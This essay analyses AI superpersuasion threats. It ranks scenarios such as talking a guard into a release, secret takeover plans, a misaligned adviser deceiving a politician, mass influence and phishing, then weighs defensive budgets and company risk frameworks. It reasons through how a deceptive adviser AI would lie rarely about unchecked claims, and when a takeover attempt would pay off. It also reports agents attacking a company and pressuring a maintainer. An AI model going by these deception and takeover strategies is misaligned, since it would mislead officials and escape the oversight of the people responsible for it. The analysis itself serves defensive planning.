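The opposite mistake is to treat success with averages as success with individuals. A model would probably predict average effects well whether or not psychology is tractable, say with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.8 if it isn't. If we started with a 20% credence that psychology is tractable, the model's success should raise that only to 22%. Large average effects can also mislead. Suppose a conversation raises the share of people who sign a petition from 40% to 60% and puts nobody off. Of every 100 people, 40 would have signed anyway, 40 refuse either way, and 20 sign because of the conversation. A persuader who needs Maria's signature, and can't tell which group she is in, has only a 20% chance of changing her decision.

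## Which AI threat scenarios depend on predicting people

Evidence that people are hard to predict should make a planner discount some AI threat scenarios heavily and others hardly at all. Some scenarios fail unless one particular person, or everyone on a list, reacts as the attacker expects, while others work no matter who responds. For example, an attacker with a 20% chance of persuading someone to sign a document will probably fail if he needs that person's signature. If any new signature will do, he can ask ten similar people and have an 89% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.8^10).

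### Grades of superpersuasion

People often argue about superpersuasion as if it were a single ability. A 2026 online essay divides persuasive ability into grades, so that people can say which grade they think is the highest possible.

| Grade | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Persuade people of some things, but less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesman |
| 2. Ordinary human | Match a friend who really wants something, or the best salesman at a local car dealership |
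| 3. Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history, who got followers to devote their lives to a new cause |
| 4a. Personalised mass leader | Do the same to a great many people at once, choosing what works best on each |
| 4b. Hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible |
| 5. Arbitrary control | Make a person do anything the body is capable of |

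Anything above grade 4a is probably impossible, according to the essay. The argument for grade 5 is that if a person can perform an action, some brain state would produce it, so a persuader only has to find that state and bring it about with words or sounds. Experimenters have triggered and suppressed seizures in rats by making certain neurons sensitive to light and then shining light on the exposed brain. But a seizure is a crude breakdown, probably much easier to cause than a coordinated act, and conversation gives far less access to the brain than opening the skull does. Conversation also reveals too little about how a particular brain works. Two computers can show the same picture and accept the same input while one runs Windows and the other Linux, and an attack on one will generally fail on the other. The attacker lacks facts that no amount of thinking can supply, as with the employee's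 password.

Grade 4b would need something like a stronger form of hypnosis. Hypnotists depend on suggestible people in a receptive state, can't get them to do just anything, and may only be working with people who play along. The author compares this to selling cars, which is possible when the buyer wants one and close to impossible otherwise. That comparison seems too strong, because AI systems in the contests with debaters won over about half of the people who had opposed a policy. However, those people lost nothing by changing their minds, and grade 4b concerns acts that people strongly resist.

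Even grade 3 may depend on circumstances as much as on skill. Rasputin had great influence over the last Russian tsar and his wife, largely because they believed he could heal their sick son, and stronger-willed people eventually murdered him. Many famous leaders also had mass publicity, such as street posters, which a system confined to a chat window lacks. On grade 4a, the author doubts that tailoring a message to each individual would work much better than writing roughly 100 versions for different types of people. Hackenburg and colleagues support this doubt with their finding that personal information hardly helped a chatbot persuade people.

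In *Import AI 462*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) calls the results of the contests with debaters and canvassers definitive on whether AI can out-persuade people. The results do put current systems above grade 2 for short text conversations about policy. They are little evidence about grade 3, because participants changed an opinion or gave away a few pence, and nobody took up a new cause in life.

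### Whether modest superiority is enough

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI system could take power without reaching the top grades of persuasive ability. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon needed only human abilities to take over states, so a system could find people with similar ambitions and help them. Dictators in the 20th century could order weapons and infrastructure built on a scale that might eventually let an AI manage without people.

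Even if these men were lucky and nobody could have picked them out beforehand, the post argues that a system could back many candidates, drop those who stall and give more help to those who advance. It could also wait years for a crisis, as Lenin did. This strategy relies on observing events rather than predicting them. In the Music Lab experiment, too, nobody could say at the start which song would win, but the download counts soon gave a good indication. Unlike a song, though, a rising dictator has enemies, and the post opens with a friend's argument that societies notice attempts to gain power and push back. History shows that people can seize a state with human powers of persuasion, but it is a poor guide to how often a deliberate attempt would work, because historians write much less about the failures.

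The post also suggests that an AI could gain influence less visibly by persuading a few well-placed people. The head of an AI company probably already expects AI to turn out well and, like anyone, is biased towards his own creation. A system that convinced him of its good intentions could gain influence over the company's software and hundreds of millions of users. Convincing him would take less skill than creating a belief from nothing, because he is already inclined to believe it. But his colleagues, investors and regulators would also have to go along with what he did next.

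One reader of the post objected that evolution has long rewarded humans for persuading one another, but not for doing mathematics, so AI should overtake people at persuasion relatively late. The debaters' defeat weakens this argument as it applies to written debate. Another reader pointed out that the cult leader Charles Manson used drugs and power games as well as words. A third asked what a system would do with power if it still needed people to run the economy. Someone answered that it would first convince everyone that AI was safe and speed up the building of robots. If so, the plan depends on people reacting as expected for years, which is much more demanding than winning over one executive.

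### Ranking the scenarios

The table ranks six scenarios from those that need the most foresight about people to those that need the least.

| Scenario | Whose response matters | What the attacker has to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Talking a guard into releasing a system | One forewarned person | What would make this person break a rule |
| A secret plan with many participants | Everyone involved | That each will cooperate and nobody will raise the alarm |
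| A trusted adviser misleading an official | One person who relies on the system | Which false claims the official won't check |
| Mass influence | Part of a large population | The average effect of each message |
| Tricking anyone in a large organisation | Any one employee | That a common trick sometimes works |
| Software intrusion | Hardly anyone | How quickly people notice and repair the damage |

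The order is a judgement, and details can change it. For example, getting a system released would take much less foresight if any one of 500 guards could do it.

The guard scenario comes first because the attacker can't choose the target, the target knows that his job is to refuse, and a clumsy attempt may end the conversation. In informal "AI box" experiments, Yudkowsky played an AI and tried to talk another person into letting him out. Some people think these experiments showed that such persuasion is feasible. The source of the persuasion grades is unconvinced, because the players knew that they were exchanging emails with Yudkowsky and not guarding anything dangerous. It adds that prisoners rarely talk their way out of prison, even though they are as intelligent as their guards. The prison comparison is good evidence about human-level persuaders, but weaker evidence about a system that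 can offer a guard much more than a prisoner could. The scenario also matters less than it once did, because companies now routinely connect their models to the internet and to millions of users.

### Secret plans

A conjunctive plan fails if any of its steps fails. Suppose such a plan needs 20 people to each react as expected. If the reactions are independent and each goes as expected with probability 0.95, the plan succeeds 36% of the time (0.95^20). A persuader who is right about four people in five would do very well as a salesman, but would complete this plan only about 1% of the time (0.8^20).

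Yudkowsky has described a plan of this general kind as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. In it, the system orders proteins from commercial laboratories and bribes or persuades an unsuspecting person to mix them. The mixture produces a tiny factory that builds better machines, which spread around the world and kill everyone at once. The computational physicist who argued that a chat log wouldn't reveal a password went through this plan in five steps, asking whether a system could get each one right in the first few tries with almost no experiments.

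| Step | The physicist's guess |
|---|---|
| Deal with the laboratories without arousing suspicion | Easy |
| Design proteins that form a working factory | Unlikely |
| Get that factory to build a better one | Not without mistakes, but mistakes here do little harm |
| Design a weapon that works on every human body | Probably impossible |
| Coordinate the attack across the whole planet | Probably impossible |

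He thinks there is a more than 99% chance that at least one step can't be computed in practice. He considers persuasion the easy step because the system only has to pass for human in brief exchanges, and the laboratory's staff are doing the ordinary work they are paid for. On this view, a proof that people are hard to model would barely affect the plan, because the plan would already fail on the chemistry and biology.

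Predicting people matters more once the system has to experiment. If its first proteins fail, it may have to rent a building, hire staff and invent a cover story, and each new employee might notice something. The physicist imagines a suspicious janitor who reports the laboratory. If the plan brings in 20 such people and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. No individual in the plan is hard to persuade, but keeping it secret requires accurate predictions about many people, including some the system never talks to.

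The physicist's conclusion covers only this plan, which he doubts a real AI would choose. His method also has a known weakness. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

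Multiplying the probabilities is valid if the probability for each stage assumes that all the earlier stages succeeded. But if they did succeed, the forecaster's original view was probably too pessimistic. This makes a large difference for a plan that depends on people. Suppose the attacker's model of people is equally likely to be excellent, predicting each reaction correctly with probability 0.99, or mediocre, with probability 0.61. The average is still 0.8, but the chance that all 20 people react as expected rises from 1% to 41%. The plan succeeds 82% of the time with an excellent model and almost never with a mediocre one, so nearly all the danger comes from the possibility that human psychology is highly predictable.

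Arbital also notes that there may be more than one way to reach a stage. If the attacker can try a second person whenever the first refuses, each of the 20 roles has a 96% chance of being filled (1 − 0.2²), and the whole plan has a 44% chance of succeeding. However, about four people will have refused by then, and any of them might tell someone.

The chance of success also affects whether a system would try to take over. Suppose a system values taking over at 100, carrying on as before at 50 and failing at 0. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 50%, so it would not attempt a plan with a 36% chance. The difficulty of predicting people may therefore deter attempts as well as defeat them. But deterrence works only on systems that judge their chances well and have something to lose by failing, and it did not stop the agent whose code a maintainer refused in the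 British government's tests.

### The trusted adviser

An adviser has far more room for error than someone running a secret plan, because unconvincing advice needn't expose anything. In 2026, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* described how a misaligned AI might deceive a politician. The paper is about AIs that outperform people at every job that can be done remotely.

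In the example, the system spends a month trying to make a politician distrust his longtime human adviser. It tells him that the adviser is undermining him. His chief of staff remarks that the adviser has been absent lately. The system fabricates a think-tank report as evidence that the adviser's foreign policy suggestions were consistently wrong. Constituents, some of them fictitious, write in to demand what the adviser told him to ignore. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the system shows him the weakest arguments available. He has learned to listen to the system because he once dismissed its warning about an infrastructure bill and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs.

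In this scenario, the system persuades the politician mainly through its record of good advice. According to the post, it is in his own interest to believe what he hears, since nearly all of it is true and useful, unlike the sales pitch people picture when they think about persuasion. A lie would look like the rest of the advice. A system that had given 200 surprising pieces of advice, 190 of them correct, could reasonably expect him to accept the next one. If he checked one claim in 20 at random, he would have a 5% chance of catching any given lie and a 40% chance of catching at least one of ten. The system would therefore do best to lie rarely, only when it matters, and about things he is unlikely to check. After months of working with him, it would have seen many times what he checks.

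This scenario needs less foresight than talking to a guard because the system learns from one person's reactions, in situations that resemble earlier ones, and models of people do best under those conditions. *Risks from AI persuasion* gives an evolutionary reason to expect the same difference. Our ancestors would have been harmed if people they had no reason to trust could easily manipulate them, so there shouldn't be many easy ways to do it. But that protection may not extend to an assistant that someone has spent a lot of time with.

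The post answers three objections, the first being that officials will be slow to adopt AI. The post replies that officials already use it, and cites the American defence secretary's announcement in January 2026 that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. A reader added a British case in which police banned Israeli football fans from a match, partly because of an earlier visit that an AI system had invented. The case shows that officials can act on a false claim without checking it. Nobody had tried to persuade the police, so it doesn't show that an AI system could choose which claim officials act on.

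Others object that people resist beliefs they have reasons to reject. According to the post, no system will convince a politician that 1 + 1 = 3, but it wouldn't need to, because it can present a request as good for his voters and his re-election. Officials who distrust a very capable adviser will also work more slowly than rivals who trust it, so competition, as well as the system itself, will pressure them to believe it.

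The last objection is that somebody will expose the lie. The post cites tobacco executives, who claimed for years that smoking was safe. The politician's system also decides which messages he sees and how it summarises them, so a correction may never reach him. If the wronged adviser gets into his office, the politician hears one argument against the many he has already accepted. A second AI system might expose the first, but only if its goals lead it to and it can detect the lie. Even then, the politician might not know which system to believe. This is the weakest of the three answers, because it mostly lists ways exposure could fail. A lie about a person who can defend himself is also riskier than a lie about something like a budget forecast.

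One reader made a more searching criticism, comparing AI systems to human technical advisers, who are often biased and tend to exaggerate the threats in their own field. Democracies have survived these advisers, and he thought AI advisers would be no worse unless events moved so fast that politicians could no longer follow the arguments. The post's author replied that a human adviser can't easily influence many decision-makers at once, or control most of what each one reads. The reader then agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to far more capable systems, but said that this problem had little to do with persuasive skill. That seems right. If officials stop checking advice because it is usually good, then evidence that AI is bad at modelling individuals would be little reason to think the scenario much safer.

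Deferring to an AI would be dangerous even if it had no hidden goal. It could be honestly mistaken about a moral question and convince people who could not check its answer.

A little evidence suggests that AI's influence could weaken over time. In an experiment that compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 with human persuaders who had an incentive to succeed, the models became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while the humans did not. But the participants hadn't built up trust in those models over months, and both models are now old.

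### Mass influence

Someone trying to influence a whole population only has to predict averages. Reaching enough people is harder. Suppose 40 million people vote and the losing side trails by one percentage point, or 400,000 votes. To win, it needs just over 200,000 of the other side's voters to switch. If a conversation changes one vote in 50, that takes about 10 million conversations. Software can easily hold that many, but 10 million voters have to agree to talk, and the other side can use software too.

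A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users can already reach people at scale, which is why grade 4a worries some people who dismiss grade 5. The person who devised the grades notes that restricting a system's access to people would prevent this kind of influence, however persuasive the system was. *Risks from AI persuasion* says the effects of persuasion through existing social media are probably overblown, and is more concerned about the time people may spend with AI assistants and companions.

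### Tricking anyone at all

A disjunctive attack succeeds if any one of its targets falls for it, whereas the 20-person plan needs everyone to comply. Suppose an attacker sends a message to 100 employees of a large organisation and each has a 1% chance of being deceived. If they respond independently, the attack has a 63% chance of success (1 − 0.99^100).

Real figures are of similar size. The usual method is phishing, sending messages that trick people into giving away passwords or clicking on harmful links. According to Keepnet (2026), a company that sells simulated phishing attacks, Verizon's annual report on data breaches gives a median click rate of 1.4% for simulated emails and 2% for simulated calls and text messages. At those rates, 100 independent attempts would produce at least one click 76% of the time by email and 87% of the time by call or text. A click isn't yet a break-in,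 but a single break-in can be expensive. Keepnet also describes the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts, which began with a ten-minute call to its help desk and cost an estimated $100 million.

Sending a message to many people also makes an attack harder to keep secret. If each of the 100 employees has a 5% chance of reporting the message, the chance that nobody does is 0.6% (0.95^100). *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month study in which more than 14,000 employees of one company received simulated phishing emails. The researchers added a button for reporting suspicious messages, and the reports allowed fast detection of new campaigns. Employees kept reporting over long periods, and the extra work for the company was acceptable. The training commonly built into such exercises did not make employees more resilient to phishing and could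 even make them more susceptible.

If 1% of 14,000 recipients fell for the message and 5% reported it, there would be about 140 victims and 700 reports. At least one victim and one report are then practically certain, and the outcome depends on which comes first. A report that arrives an hour later may not matter to an attacker who can use a stolen password within a minute, but it will matter a great deal to one who has to stay hidden for months.

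The chance of at least one success also depends on whether the employees' responses are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the message is good enough to deceive each employee with probability 0.1, and a 90% chance that it would deceive nobody. Each employee's overall chance of being deceived is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to 10%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes a related error, in which someone lists many routes to an outcome and slightly overestimates each. For example, if ten mutually exclusive routes each have a 2% chance and a forecaster gives each 5%, the total is 50% instead of 20%. A long list of possible attacks is therefore no better evidence of danger than a long list of obstacles is of safety.

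### Choosing whom to approach

Even predictions as weak as the digital twins' would help an attacker choose targets. Suppose that people's true susceptibility to a message and a model's predictions of it both follow a bell curve and correlate at r = 0.2. Of a million people, 10,000 belong to the most susceptible 1%. An attacker who picked 10,000 people at random would find about 100 of them. An attacker who picked the 10,000 people with the highest predictions would find about 340, though more than 96% of the people picked would still be outside the most susceptible 1%.

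This advantage is most useful when each failed attempt is risky. Suppose only the most susceptible 1% of recipients fall for the message, always doing so, and 5% of recipients report it. An attacker who approaches people one at a time, picking them at random, has a 17% chance of succeeding before anyone reports him. If he uses the predictions to pick them, each approach has a 3.4% chance of success, and his chance of succeeding before the first report rises to 40% (0.034/0.084). This assumes that the people he picks are as likely as anyone else to report him. The correlation of 0.2 comes from predicting survey answers, and nobody has shown that models can predict susceptibility to fraud equally well.

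Targeting doesn't help with the guard, because the attacker doesn't choose who the guard is. It helps a little with a secret plan, because the attacker can look for people who are unlikely to talk, but all of them still have to cooperate.

### Routes that hardly involve persuasion

Many ways of getting people to act require little insight into them. *My brush with superhuman persuasion* concludes that bribery and blackmail are the most effective forms of persuasion, because the target doesn't have to believe that the act is good. A bribe requires only money, and blackmail requires a damaging fact about the target, which an AI system may find by searching stolen files without understanding the target's personality. Some writers count bribery and blackmail as superpersuasion, while others use the term only for winning people over with words, so two people can expect the same events and still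 disagree about whether superpersuasion is possible.

Software intrusion depends even less on predicting people. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of data breaches now begin with an attacker exploiting a software flaw. This was more common than using stolen passwords for the first time in the annual study's 19 years. These findings show that attackers often get in without deceiving anybody. The data come from 2025 and mostly concern human criminals, so they don't measure how often an AI system acting alone would succeed.

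The one thing intruders still have to predict about people is how long they will take to patch a known flaw. Verizon says AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. An attacker that fast can badly misjudge this delay and still get in before the patch is installed.

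## Setting priorities while the answer is unknown

Patching software faster protects an organisation whether or not human psychology is tractable, but training staff to resist a system that tailors its persuasion to each of them is worth much more if psychology is tractable. Someone with a limited budget has to choose between such measures before researchers know the answer. A simple calculation can show how likely tractability must be to justify a different choice, and how much it is worth paying to find out first.

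### A choice between two programmes

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose manipulation by AI systems will cause a loss of 100 if psychology is tractable and still 10 if it isn't, because crude tricks work on some people even when nobody can model their psychology. Other routes to harm, such as software intrusion, will cause a loss of 50 either way. One programme would cut the losses from manipulation by 30%, and a security programme would cut the other losses by 20%. The planner can fund only one.

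The manipulation programme would save 30 if psychology is tractable and 3 if it isn't, while the security programme would save 10 in both cases. If the planner puts the probability of tractability at 20%, the manipulation programme saves 8.4 on average (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 3), which is less than 10, so she should choose the security programme. The table gives the losses that would remain.

| Programme | Loss if tractable | Loss if not | Expected loss at 20% |
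|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 60 | 78 |
| Manipulation | 120 | 57 | 69.6 |
| Security | 140 | 50 | 68 |

If the probability of tractability is p, the manipulation programme saves 3 + 27p, which exceeds 10 when p is above 7/27, or about 26%. Planners who put the probability at 20% and 30% should therefore fund different programmes, while planners who put it at 1% and 20% should make the same choice despite disagreeing much more about psychology. The sizes of the losses matter as much as the probability. If manipulation would cause a loss of 200 instead of 100 in the tractable case, the threshold would fall to about 12%.

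If the planner could learn the answer before choosing, she would fund the manipulation programme if psychology were tractable and the security programme otherwise, saving 14 on average (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10). That is 4 more than she can save without knowing. This difference is the value of information, and it is the most she should give up for a certain answer.

Real tests don't give certain answers. One test might raise her estimate to 43% or lower it to 11%, with a 28% chance of the higher figure. If the estimate rose, she would switch to the manipulation programme and expect to save about 14.6. If it fell, she would stay with the security programme and save 10. On average she would save 11.3, so the test is worth about 1.3, roughly a third of what a certain answer would be worth.

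A test is worth nothing to her if no result would change her choice. For example, if a model correctly predicted average effects, her estimate might rise from 20% to 22%, and she would still fund the security programme. Information is worth most to people who are close to changing their choice. Learning the answer for certain would be worth 5.2 to someone whose estimate is 26%, but only 0.4 to someone whose estimate is 2%.

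### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that losses from other routes don't depend on psychology, but many software intrusions begin with a deceived employee. If those losses would be 80 instead of 50 when psychology is tractable, the security programme would save 16 in that case, and the planner should choose it unless she thinks tractability is more than 33% likely. The dependence could also favour the manipulation programme. If a persuasive system talked managers out of half the security programme's measures, that programme would save only 5 in the tractable case, and the planner should choose the manipulation programme if she thinks tractability is more than 22% likely.

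Most budgets can also be divided, and the first part of a programme usually achieves more than the last. If half the money buys 60% of each programme's benefit, splitting the budget saves 11 on average, more than spending it all on either programme. The planner therefore needs to know where the next euro would do more good, which changes as she spends, and may not need to decide which problem is more important.

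Waiting for an answer also delays the programme. If the delay loses 10% of what the chosen programme would have saved, the planner's expected savings with the test fall from 11.3 to 10.2, and the test is hardly worth waiting for. She could start the security programme at once and switch later, but by then manipulation may be harder to resist. For instance, people who have come to trust a dishonest adviser may not welcome having the advice questioned. If a late start reduced the manipulation programme's effect from 30% to 10%, it would save only 10 even in the tractable case, and switching would gain nothing. This is a reason to run a small manipulation programme from early on, so that trained people and tested methods exist if the evidence changes.

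Finally, research on manipulation can do harm if its records leak. A 2% chance of a leak that would add 100 to the losses raises the expected losses by 2, which outweighs the test's benefit. If the leaked data would be dangerous only when psychology is tractable, the expected increase is 0.4 and the test is still worth running. Whether a study is worth doing can therefore depend on how securely the laboratory keeps its records.

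### Expected loss and the worst case

The calculation so far minimises expected loss, the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. A planner could instead choose the programme that leaves the smallest loss in the worst case. In the example, the worst case is that psychology is tractable. The manipulation programme leaves a loss of 120 in that case and the security programme leaves 140, so she would choose the manipulation programme.

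Planning for the worst case makes most sense when the harm can't be undone. An insurer can cover a bad year with the income from good ones, but a country that loses control of its government to an AI system may never regain it. Worst-case planning also doesn't require an estimate of how likely it is that human psychology is predictable, which nobody knows how to measure.

The objection is that she ignores probability even when it is informative. She would choose the manipulation programme even if tractability had only a one in a thousand chance, when that programme would save about 3 on average and the security programme would save 10. Her choice also depends on which cases she has thought of. If a colleague pointed out that a hidden flaw in widely used software could raise the other losses to 500, with manipulation causing only 10, that would become her worst case. The manipulation programme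 would then leave a loss of 507 and the security programme 410, so she would have to switch to the security programme, however unlikely the flaw is.

Expected loss has the opposite weakness, because the result can look exact even though it rests on a guessed probability. A planner could reasonably have written 30% instead of 20%. Expected loss also treats one disaster with a loss of 100 as no worse than ten accidents with a loss of 10 each. The planner can correct for this by assigning a larger loss to an irreversible disaster, but that number is also a guess, and it may determine the result.

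A planner who can't decide between the two rules can do fairly well under both by dividing the budget. With the falling returns described above, an equal split leaves an expected loss of 67, lower than under either programme alone. In the worst case it leaves a loss of 126, compared with 120 for the manipulation programme alone and 140 for the security programme alone.

### How much attention manipulation deserves

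Writers on AI risk disagree about whether manipulation gets too much attention or too little. One recent review of the psychological literature concludes that extreme persuasion of individuals is unlikely to be a serious threat at present, and that some other defences against AI risk are probably more effective and easier to build.

Its author found that most well-known techniques for influencing people have small or unreliable effects. People who agree to a small request are somewhat more likely to agree to a larger one, but the first request explains only 2–3% of the variation in whether they comply. Starting with an outrageous request and retreating to a modest one makes people more likely to say yes, but has no reliable effect on whether they follow through. The 1957 report that hidden messages increased Coca-Cola sales at a cinema was fabricated. People with manipulative personalities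 are on average no more intelligent than others, although popular books often describe them as brilliant.

The review provides good evidence that there are few simple tricks for controlling people. But most of that evidence comes from humans using one technique at a time, and AI systems have already beaten champion debaters by supplying many arguments. Nearly all of the change in opinion disappeared within months, though, so the debaters' defeat doesn't refute the review. The reviewer is more worried about people who come to depend on an AI companion, and wants more research on influence over long periods.

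*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* takes the opposite view. Its author has run exercises in which participants play out a future where AI systems make AI research a hundred times faster. The participants must decide how persuasive those systems are, and the author thinks most guess too low. Since the systems are imaginary, nobody can check who is right. The author's stronger argument is that officials will have good reasons to trust advice that is nearly always correct.

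A third writer believes the danger has already arrived. In this account, technology companies record how billions of people react to what they see, including how fast they scroll past a post, and automated experiments can use these records to find anyone's weaknesses. The writer claims that the best influence systems have become ten times as effective every four years, and urges people who work on AI safety to cover their webcams and keep smartphones out of rooms where they discuss sensitive matters.

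A tenfold gain every four years would mean a hundredfold gain in eight, which is hard to reconcile with the tiny effects that rigorous studies of political advertising find. The writer could answer that companies and governments keep their best methods secret, but secrecy could explain almost any lack of evidence. The advice to cover a webcam is still sound even if the risk is low, because it costs almost nothing and also protects against ordinary hackers.

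The review and the exercises differ less than their conclusions suggest. The review mostly covers short attempts to influence people, while the exercises concern systems that people have used and trusted for a long time. Both could justify research on what happens when someone relies on an AI system for a year. They would still differ on whether to fund training that helps people resist influence in a single conversation. The review has the better evidence on that question, since the effects of one conversation usually fade.

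### Measures useful under either answer

Some measures reduce losses from both manipulation and other routes. In the example, the expected loss without any programme is 78, so a general programme would have to cut all losses by about 13% to match the 10 that the security programme saves. If it cut them by 15%, it would save 11.7 on average. It would remain the best choice after either test result, so the planner could start it without waiting for the result.

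Requiring a second approval for important actions can help whether or not human psychology is highly predictable. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of deceiving each employee. If two employees have to approve a payment and they judge it independently, his chance of success falls from 20% to 4%. If psychology is predictable enough to give him a 90% chance with each, it falls only from 90% to 81%, so the rule helps much less in the case that worries people most. It also achieves little if the second employee trusts the first, or if both rely on a summary from the same AI system.

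Rules that leave less to judgement hold up better against a very persuasive attacker. Fraudsters used a faked video call to get the engineering firm Arup to make large transfers. If Arup had required someone to call the finance chief on a number already on file before releasing the money, the fraudsters would have had to intercept that call too, however convincing their video was.

Delays can help because persuasive effects fade, but their design matters. Many governments let customers cancel certain purchases within a few days, and about 40 years of evidence suggests that these cooling-off periods do little. According to one study, only about 1% of customers who receive written notice of the right use it, probably because people tend to leave things as they are. A better rule might be that an unusual official order lapses unless the official confirms it a week later, so that doing nothing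 is the safe option. This wouldn't work in an emergency, and a week may be too short for much of the persuasive effect to fade.

An official also needs sources of advice that don't all depend on the same system. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, a researcher told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, and about 65% continued to the highest voltage. Only 10% did so when two other participants, who were really Milgram's assistants, refused to go on. Volunteers could see those refusals for themselves, whereas an AI adviser might keep dissent from reaching an official. It is also unclear whether friends or relatives can correct a belief that a chatbot has reinforced, because the review of the psychological literature found no research on this.

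*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* suggests giving AI systems with conflicting goals the means to check one another's claims and report lies to people. It also advises governments against large memory banks shared by many copies of a model, because the copies could use them to coordinate a deception. Developers could offer a model something it wants in return for admitting its lies, or train it to stop telling a particular lie, though only after an official has noticed it. The author doubts that any of these measures would solve the problem. But separate memories and independent checks would also limit the damage from honest mistakes or a stolen password, so they are worth having even if AI systems never become very persuasive.

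An attacker who can't predict how people will react has to experiment on them, and, as the computational physicist argued, each experiment risks detection. The physicist suggests that watching for experiments by AI systems could become an important safety measure, and that other powerful AI systems could help. People who receive a strange request also need an easy way to report it.

This protection is weakest if psychology is tractable, because an attacker with an excellent model of people would need few trials. It also fails if the experiments look like normal business. A company that tests new features on millions of users every day could run a manipulative experiment without users noticing, because each sees only their own conversation. Someone with access to the company's records would have to look for the pattern.

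*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI extended its monitoring of models in training and testing after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems that investigate them. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

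A system that looks for things like unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards might catch an agent that creates fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, whether or not the maintainer would have given in. It would be less likely to catch one false sentence in a year of good advice, because the sentence need not involve any of those things.

### What companies and governments have chosen

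In December 2023, OpenAI named persuasion as one of four risks it would track under its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it tests models for severe dangers. The others were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models acting autonomously. At the most serious level of the persuasion category, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which it could hardly do unless human psychology were tractable.

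OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To be tracked, a risk also has to be plausible, measurable and new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and its harm has to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet these criteria, but did not go through them one by one. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentioned its support for laws and technical standards that help people trace where content came from.

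According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would still address the risk of persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, through limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be shifting persuasion from a core risk to a broader question for society and regulators.

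The stated reasons fit mass persuasion fairly well, because propagandists had reached millions of people long before 2021 and changes of opinion tend to fade, so the harm is often neither new nor permanent. They fit the trusted adviser less well. If an AI system deceived an official into starting a war, thousands of people could die, and that harm would be irreversible. OpenAI did keep studying some related abilities in its research categories, which are for risks that need more work before the company can track them properly. One category covers models that carry out long plans by themselves, including by tricking people when necessary, and another covers deception that undermines safeguards.

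In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion had not even become a research category. He had thought it one of the best parts of the original framework, and noted that other companies' similar documents lacked it. Writing about models that copy themselves, he argued that a company will fail if it defends only against moves it can describe in detail. The argument also applies to persuasion, since a better persuader may find approaches that nobody has listed. But a company still needs some idea of how the harm would happen to choose its defences.

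OpenAI's formal risk documents cover manipulation again because of European rules. Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the code and a Californian law, covers the same four. It defines severe harm much more broadly than the Preparedness Framework does, and includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

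OpenAI still treats manipulation differently from the other three risks. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, it defines three tiers of increasing danger and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It has no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach there "exploratory". It believes monitoring after release may deal with influence operations better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable for a campaign that uses many accounts, because the pattern may appear only once the model is in use, but it is less reassuring for an adviser that deceives one person in private.

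OpenAI's later changes have not restored persuasion to the Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise the framework, but its plans concerned monitoring, alignment and security, and did not mention persuasion. It was still using the April 2025 version on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a new model had reached the most serious level for cyberattacks. In October, OpenAI changed the Model Spec, to which it had assigned part of the problem. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the Model Spec now has five core values. One of them, human agency, means helping users make their own decisions. OpenAI admitted that its models do not yet fully follow the new version.

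Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction when it added manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. Google DeepMind said the addition was part of an effort to stay ahead of emerging risks.

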